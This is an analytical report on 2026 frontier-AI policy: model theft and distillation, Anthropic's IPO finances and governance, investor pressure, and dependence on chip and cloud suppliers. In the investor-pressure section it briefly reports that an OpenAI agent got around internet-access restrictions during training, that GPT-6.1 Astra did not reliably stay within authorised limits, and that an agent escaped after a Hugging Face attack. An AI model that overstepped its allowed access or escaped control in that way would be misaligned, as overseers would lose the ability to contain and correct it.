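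Theft of other AI secrets is better documented in court. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while involved with technology companies in China. The case shows that an employee can take valuable secrets from one of the industry's best-defended companies, though Ding did not take a frontier model. National Law Review reported that in November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI, including on foreign misuse of the technology.

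### Copying through a model's answers

The evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, is much stronger. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. The findings, carried by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, include Chinese researchers' own records of using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. The documents also show the Chinese government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

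American accusations go further. Yusuf Mahmood testified to a House committee that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing capabilities this way in a February 2026 memo. In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

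The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency followed in September with a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. China's embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's progress (CNN, carried by Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026)).

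The same report repeats Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If the figures are right, such copying is hard to stop partly because a usage limit low enough to catch the average fraudulent account would also catch many ordinary customers. Anthropic took the numbers from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and American developers have a commercial reason to complain about cheaper Chinese competitors.

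Chinese companies clearly use American models' answers to copy them. It is much less clear how much this copying has contributed to the companies' best models, or whether the Chinese government has directed any of the covert campaigns, even if the agencies are right that it is aware of them.

Whether distillation counts as "theft" is also disputed. It is a common technique and is not illegal in itself, though using false accounts breaks a developer's terms and may break the law. When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese regulators defended the technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month. In May, Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the Reuters findings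 suggest he was right.

### Whether a state project would be safer from spies

The Manhattan Project failed to keep the design of its plutonium bomb secret, although people who want a state programme for security reasons often point to it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, joined Los Alamos in 1944, worked on the bomb and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of its design before the first test. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans relied on their judgement. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the bomb. At least two other people at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, had also passed on secrets.

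The Army wanted to compartmentalize the scientists' work at Los Alamos, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let them discuss problems across groups because he thought they would solve them faster. AI companies face the same choice between security and speed, and a government in a hurry might well choose speed, as Oppenheimer did.

RAND lists several modern American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Government vetting and guarded buildings reduce the risk of a breach but don't eliminate it.

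A central project would also bring together every developer's best methods, so one successful spy could take them all. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development with companies would. The danger might be greatest during the merger, when staff and weights would be moving and new security rules would not yet be working properly.

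Leaving the work with several companies has the opposite problem, because a thief can choose the weakest. Suppose five developers have equally good models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is about 67%. A single project would then be safer even if its risk were twice that of any one company. But the risks probably aren't independent, because a state that can defeat one developer's security can probably defeat similar security elsewhere. If any attack that worked on one company would work on all five, the chance is 20%, and merging them into a single project reduces it only if the project is better protected than they were.

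A state project could be better protected, mainly because it would not have to sell anything. It could keep its weights in a few isolated buildings, and foreign companies could not copy a model they were unable to query. A private developer could get much of the same protection while staying private if it kept its best model off the market and had help from intelligence agencies, but it would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

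## Investors, spending commitments and the pressure to grow

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the first by a company that does little except develop frontier AI. The filing gives outsiders a much better idea of how much income a developer could afford to give up. Anthropic has enough cash to stop work for several months if a government asked it to. Stopping its growth would be much harder, because it has promised its suppliers many times what it earns in a year.

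### Anthropic's income, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. Yet its net loss for the half-year was more than $80 billion, about five times its revenue.

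Most of that loss was an accounting effect and did not mean that Anthropic was running out of money. The company had raised much of its funding through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the right to exchange became worth more, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. thezvi puts these revaluations at $72.4 billion for the half-year and calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period.

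At the end of June, Anthropic still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. In November, investors bought 980 million shares in its IPO at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a private sale at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the public shares and kept the proceeds, so Anthropic received roughly $105 billion before fees. With the June balance, that makes about $237 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since. It made a small operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

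OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so its ability to wait is harder to judge. In December 2025 Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion and reported that the company expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. Anthropic then expected to become profitable in 2028, but it made an operating profit two years early. OpenAI had also planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, but Altman postponed the sale after the Hugging Face attack, probably until 2027. Until then OpenAI must persuade private investors each time it needs more money.

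### Payments promised in advance

By November Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Its sales in October were running at $81 billion a year, so the commitments equalled about 11 years of revenue at that rate. If OpenAI's commitments still total $1.4 trillion, they equal about 28 years of its revenue at the late-November rate.

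Some of the $900.9 billion is more firmly committed than the rest. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a lower figure, at least $417 billion, which excludes contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. As thezvi and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describe the largest named contracts, Anthropic could leave some much more easily than others.

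| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once the initial terms end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | $111 billion | Mostly no |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Mostly no |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Mostly no |

These contracts put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders can, because it can disappoint shareholders without breaking a contract. Data centres take years to build, so a developer has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic signed for amounts that make sense only if its sales keep rising quickly. If they don't, it will still owe most of the payments, including those to Google, whether or not it uses the machines.

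The commitments also grow quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies had amended and extended the deal, raising the monthly payment at full capacity to two and a half times that amount. If a government waits a year to ask a company for a concession, the company may have far less room to agree.

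### The cost of a six-month halt

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents computers to Anthropic, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If the US government then asked Anthropic to stop for six months to rebuild its security, the bill from this one supplier over that period would be about $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's whole revenue for the first half of 2026.

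But Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI at most $18.6 billion for such a halt. If the halt began after March 2027 and Anthropic gave notice on the first day, it would owe about three months' payments, or $9.3 billion. It would then lose the computers, and a competitor might rent them. Anthropic's revenue has also grown so fast that the comparison with the first half of the year is out of date. At October's pace, $18.6 billion is less than three months of sales.

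The halt might also cover only training. Anthropic could then keep selling its existing models and use some of the idle chips to serve customers, so its income would continue for a while.

In the worst case, Anthropic would stop selling as well. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion (revenue of $16.96 billion plus the operating loss). Two quarters at that level would cost $35 billion, and adding the full SpaceXAI bill brings the total to about $54 billion. This counts some payments twice, because the company was already paying SpaceXAI in the third quarter, but payments to other suppliers are rising too. The total is less than a quarter of the cash Anthropic would have after its share sale. The company could therefore get through six months with no income, though it would be spending money it had raised for later growth.

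The larger financial loss would come after the halt. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and by the end of the halt it would have no models that new. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best freely downloadable models are only about four months behind those of the leading companies. A developer that stopped alone for six months might return to find that customers could get something as good for the cost of running it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

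The company would avoid much of this loss if every American developer stopped at the same time, because customers would have fewer places to go and its old models would keep more of their value. Foreign and freely downloadable models would still take some sales. A long delay would therefore cost each company less if a government imposed it on all of them, which is one reason companies prefer proposals for an industry-wide slowdown.

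One case, from a period of extraordinary growth, suggests that a government could delay a release by two or three weeks without threatening a developer's finances. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept Anthropic's two best models from nearly all customers for most of 18 days, but its revenue still rose 145% that quarter. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models and had little time to switch providers.

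Reserving the best model for the state would be closer to a long halt, because the developer would keep paying to train models that it could not sell widely. If the government compensated Anthropic by replacing six months of its revenue at October's pace, it would spend about $40 billion, 200 times the maximum value of the company's Pentagon agreement, though Anthropic would probably keep some of its sales. The government could afford that amount, but Congress would have to approve it, and other developers would expect the same treatment.

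### Who can overrule investors

The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation some freedom to accept such losses. According to the prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they have to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board that agreed to a costly pause because it feared a dangerous model would have a good defence if shareholders sued.

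The duty gives the public little power to demand such a pause. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a board for failing to weigh these interests properly, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Anthropic's directors could therefore accept or refuse a government's request, and could probably defend either choice as serving the public.

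Anthropic has gone further than the law requires and kept most voting power away from ordinary investors.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | The other 50.1% |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
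| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | Generally nothing |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Certain special matters |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the F share, so Amodei can't control the company alone. If they don't reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The F share's voting weight adjusts when the company issues new shares, so later investors can't dilute the founders' control.

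The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, but its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, do not run the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that the founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three, two of whom are Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. It is therefore a weaker safeguard against the founders than against investors.

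This arrangement should last as long as at least three founders remain. If the number stays below three for 90 days, the company begins a 450-day transition and then cancels the F share. The Trust would still choose most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover.

Investors knew all this when they bought. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public duties. But investors reportedly asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and the price ended above the planned range. They may have accepted the risk of a costly pause, or thought that the founders would never order one.

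Anthropic's voting rules stop outsiders from forcing the company to put profit first, but its founders still have a financial reason to care about the share price. They have promised 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity, but each holds more than 240 million shares, so the remaining 20% is worth about $4 billion per founder at the November price. Employees also own shares.

Investors don't always want a company to resist the government. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, a shareholder who cared only about profit might well have told it to accept the military's terms and keep its customers. Founders who can ignore investors can also hold out longer against officials. Amodei made this point when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, saying that the company would bend to neither business nor political pressure and that the money it had just raised strengthened its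 position.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held only about 26% of the shares at that point, but it appoints and can remove the directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper this is a stronger rule than Anthropic's, whose directors must balance mission and returns. But nearly the same people sat on both OpenAI boards after the reorganisation, so the Foundation was hardly an independent check. The rule also wouldn't help a government that wanted a military model rather than a safer one.

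OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not make the decision last because the company depended on investors' money and employees' work. The directors owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, and they dismissed Altman because they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capital investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable shares, pressed them to reverse the decision. Altman was back five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Anthropic now has enough cash to be less vulnerable to threats from investors, but it depends on its staff just as much.

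### Evidence of investor pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This change matters greatly to a government that hoped developers would stop by themselves when a model became too dangerous.

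The company took a similar position in its S-1. By thezvi's reading, it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its AI research. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times points out that Anthropic released what it called its best model ten days after Amodei's September call for a slower pace across the industry. The release shows how little the call changed his company's plans in the short run, though it didn't quite contradict him, since he had asked for a collective slowdown.

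These decisions don't prove that investors were responsible. The February policy refers to competitors, and even a developer with no shareholders might refuse to fall behind a company it considered less careful. But pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from competitors, because investors are paying for a position at the frontier. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the share sale, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". An investor who believes that will see a unilateral pause as a threat to most of his investment's value.

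Even so, Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue. It limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators. The Mythos decision is better evidence, because the company had a finished product that customers wanted. It skipped image and video generators partly to save computing power for research and safety work, and a purely commercial company might have made the same choice.

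OpenAI's actions are the strongest evidence that a developer under financial pressure can stop. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

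OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a company that always put growth first would have released it and accepted the risk. OpenAI's annualised revenue then stopped growing for two months while Anthropic's rose, perhaps partly because of the delay. Even so, OpenAI could seek new money in November at a valuation above $1 trillion, so investors were apparently willing to tolerate delays to both the model and the share sale.

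They also had reason to want the delays. After the Hugging Face attack, another escaped agent could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so stopping for a few weeks protected the value of their shares. OpenAI kept its existing products on sale throughout. The pauses show that a developer can stop when the danger is obvious and threatens the company itself. They are weaker evidence that it would give up its best model for months because officials saw a danger that customers and investors did not. OpenAI also chose what to stop and when to restart.

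## Dependence on cloud providers and chip makers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so a government that took control of either company would gain its researchers, model weights and contracts, but few computers. To train a new model, the government would also need the company's suppliers to cooperate, or the power to compel them. The problem is smaller with Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own many of their data centres, but they too depend on chip factories owned by other companies.

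### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most developers train their models. Google designs a competing chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. None of these companies makes its own chips. For the most advanced ones, the manufacturer is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips go into servers in data centres with a large electricity supply, and developers rent the servers.

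| Step | Main companies | Who can refuse, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | The designer chooses its customers |
| Manufacture | TSMC | TSMC divides its limited capacity among the designers |
| Ownership of the chips | Cloud providers, and finance companies that lease out equipment | An owner can usually reclaim its machines if the developer stops paying |
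| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and smaller firms | SpaceXAI can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027; others can refuse to sell more than they have promised |

Washington has the least control over chip manufacturing. A priority order could make Nvidia serve the government before its other customers, but it could not make a factory in Taiwan produce more. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, though most of its most advanced production remains in Taiwan. Anthropic's S-1 lists natural disasters, tension with China, power failures and trade restrictions as threats to this supply, according to NDTV Profit. Even without a crisis, TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, according to the same filing as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

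Nvidia and TSMC don't publish the terms on which they allocate scarce chips, so more is known about data centre contracts. Most of those Anthropic has signed bind it for years. Its leases of Broadcom equipment bind both sides unless one defaults, so Broadcom can't take the machines back for a better customer. Its contract with SpaceXAI is the exception, because either side can leave without giving a reason once the initial terms end. In November an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that the SpaceXAI deal would not last beyond mid-2027. According to Infobae, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite.

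Leaving would be expensive for SpaceX too. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one customer, unnamed in SpaceX's third-quarter accounts, provided 34.5% of that quarter's revenue, and that Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic.

A supplier can also cause trouble without breaking its contract, by delivering late or refusing to sell extra capacity when the developer needs it most. In a confidential draft of its S-1, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if the computing power it gets from other companies is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

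Banks have recently joined the AI chip supply chain. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A government that seized the equipment would therefore face compensation claims from the leasing company and its lenders as well as from Anthropic.

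### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

Several of Anthropic's suppliers sell competing models, and some own part of the company. The stakes below are from before the share sale. Bloomberg calculated them from the October filing, and Hindustan Times published the figures.

| Supplier | What it provides | Financial interest in Anthropic | Competing AI business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud services, Trainium chips | About 9%, plus notes convertible into a further 11% | Its own models |
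| Google | Cloud services, TPUs | At least 6.6% | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Cloud services with Nvidia chips | An investor | Its own models and a 24% stake in OpenAI |
| Broadcom | Leased equipment built around TPUs | May receive up to $42 billion in convertible notes | None |
| SpaceXAI | Cloud services with Nvidia chips | None reported | Grok |

Nvidia is another investor, according to Fortune (2026). Broadcom has two roles in the chain because it also helps design the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft is $44.9 billion in the public S-1, up from $31.4 billion in the confidential draft.

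The shares give these companies little formal control. Amazon's non-voting shares give it neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its stake is also capped at 12%, although Amazon can waive the cap. The suppliers have more influence through computing power and sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The three companies learn Anthropic's prices and terms through these sales, and Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that this could influence how they allocate computing power.

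These overlapping interests make suppliers awkward partners for a national project. If the government made Anthropic its main contractor, Google would have to supply computing power to a project that competed with its own laboratory, though it would gain as an Anthropic shareholder. If the government chose Google instead, Anthropic would have to worry about its access to computing power. Officials would also have to judge advice from companies with conflicting financial interests. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June may have been sincere, but Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and competes with it.

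Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on cloud providers and chip makers. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, other firms will provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the chips itself, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic is also designing its own chips and that OpenAI has developed one with Broadcom. Such moves make the developers less dependent on cloud providers, but they do much less to reduce dependence on TSMC, because the new chips still have to be manufactured. They also give the government more companies to deal with.

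### What OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft says about AGI

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which the companies defined as a "highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until then, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and was the only cloud provider through which other businesses could build OpenAI's models into their software. Verification would also have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI (2025) published these terms.

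The companies dropped this arrangement in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least their third revision since the start of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, they made the change because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, and in return an announcement of AGI could no longer end its rights.

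The current agreement, summarised by OpenAI (2026), lets OpenAI sell through any cloud provider, but its products still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel has also been dropped and that OpenAI has no duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

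If a government took over OpenAI and reserved its best model for the state, this would probably conflict with Microsoft's licence, whether or not anyone called the model AGI. Microsoft could ask for compensation. It would have a lot to lose, since it earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September, almost 11% of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

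The licence also affects security. Microsoft's lasting rights under the 2025 terms included model weights. If they still do, a government that wants to protect OpenAI's weights must also protect Microsoft. Research methods are becoming less exposed, because OpenAI is ending transfers of them except where Microsoft needs them to sell products, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports.

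Private contracts can constrain the state's access to AI models. In 2025, a new contract clause allowed OpenAI to give national security agencies access to its models through any cloud provider. Before that, an agency whose secure systems ran on Amazon's cloud could not simply connect OpenAI's models to them, even if it needed them urgently.

### What requisition would take, and from whom

If the government had the legal power to take computing capacity for a national project, it might try to take only what developers use for research and leave the capacity that serves customers alone. Anthropic's accounts make this look possible. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s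 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

In practice, Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how this worked at Rainier, an Amazon data centre project spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic used most of Rainier's million Trainium 2 chips to answer users' requests. In the evening it used some of them for training, and it paused that work during the day when demand rose. If the government took all of Rainier, Claude's users would lose service. If it took only the evening hours, it would have to stop its work every morning. Rainier is only one of the projects Anthropic uses, and its uses may have changed since, but the example shows why officials can't divide capacity neatly.

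Who lost computing capacity would also depend on who ran the project. If Anthropic did the work, the government could redirect Anthropic's research computers, and the public would mainly lose the company's next commercial model. If another organisation ran the project, Anthropic would have less capacity for its own research. A project that needed several developers' capacity would probably also take capacity from Google's and Microsoft's other customers, including businesses unconnected to frontier AI.

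Ordering new computers would avoid this, but it would be slow. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. A priority order could move the government to the front of the queue, though another buyer would then wait longer for its chips.

Seized chips would not all suit the same model. Engineers can copy a model's weights to any machine with enough memory, but to run quickly, the software that carries out the calculations has to match a chip's memory, arithmetic and connections to other chips. Code that works well on Nvidia's GPUs needs substantial changes for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Training is harder to move than answering requests because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and the slowest can hold up the rest.

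Anthropic has already written software that distributes tasks across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, but it still told investors that moving to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. A developer that had always used one type of chip would presumably find the move harder. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use them. A national project that pooled the country's chips would therefore have several large groups of machines with different chips, and might struggle to use them all for one training run.

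The government would also take capacity from companies that run its own services. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and civilian agencies and intelligence services rent from some of the same companies. They do so because few other firms can run data centres on that scale and these providers have built separate facilities for classified work.

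This objection to requisition is easy to overstate, because most government services, such as payrolls and databases, run on ordinary processors that would be of little use for training a frontier model. The government could requisition only the AI chips. Agencies that use AI heavily are most at risk, since they need the same chips as the project. For example, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, could compete for computers with the Pentagon's own AGI programme.

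### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that if the United States overcame these problems, a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4 and 500 times the size of the largest run known in mid-2025. The paper does not recommend or predict such a project.

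Their first calculation starts from a budget. At its peak, the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of US output, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. If the project spent that much in each of three years, it could do the following amount of work in a 100-day run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The first 0.8 is the share of the budget that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of spending, assuming chips do 30% more work per dollar each year. The next figures are the operations per second that a dollar bought in 2025 and the number of seconds in 100 days. The project would achieve 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, and the final 2 reflects faster, less precise arithmetic.

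The second calculation is based on projected Nvidia sales in the United States rather than on the budget. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Using them all for 100 days would give about 3 × 10^29 operations. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because an Apollo-sized budget is close to what Berg and Ho expected companies to spend anyway. Most of the project's advantage would come from using everyone's chips for one model. They thought this alone would multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

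Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. They thought this was feasible because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to speed up construction. But they assumed 40% utilisation, and chips still use a good deal of power while waiting for data. If the chips drew full power throughout, the same method would give about 18.5 gigawatts. Electricity supply could then limit the project more than Berg and Ho expected.

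Private spending has since easily exceeded Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Even if only half of that buys AI hardware in the United States, that is about $365 billion, or about one and a half times the budget. Their power figure also looks less extreme now. Anthropic alone arranged about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, though this will arrive over several years at many sites, whereas Berg and Ho imagined all 7.4 gigawatts in one place. Rainier, one of the largest projects of 2025, needed about one gigawatt across three states.

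Private companies have raised the money without a national project, but no one has yet tested whether the necessary power can be concentrated. The training run can't be judged before the end of 2027. Faster private growth also weakens the case for public spending, because a government buying chips on this scale would compete with companies for TSMC's output and might mainly raise prices. Berg and Ho did not account for such price effects. They warned that a war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to prompt a national project, could cut off the project's supply of chips.

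### Computing power as a point of control

This dependence may make the government's task easier. A handful of companies design the chips, one makes most of them, and a few more own the largest data centres. Officials could therefore influence frontier AI by putting pressure on these suppliers instead of the developers. The suppliers have factories, land and grid connections that they cannot hide or move abroad, and many also want government contracts.

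The United States already uses this approach against foreign developers. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. So Washington can forbid TSMC to supply a customer, but it can't order TSMC to produce more.

The US government could do something similar at home if Congress gave it the power. A ban on renting more than a certain amount of computing power to an unlicensed developer would need the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies. Developers' long contracts would make the ban easier to enforce, because a company that had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to American data centres could not quickly move its training elsewhere. The government could also cut off a developer's computing power without understanding its models.

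Chips are also easy to count. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed, it passes 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order, in about 29 days. An official who knew how many chips a company rented, and for how long, could therefore estimate the largest model it might have trained without seeing any of its code. The same order had required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, so a register of computing resources would not be a new idea. It would be useful to a government that now learns of training runs mainly through voluntary disclosure by companies.

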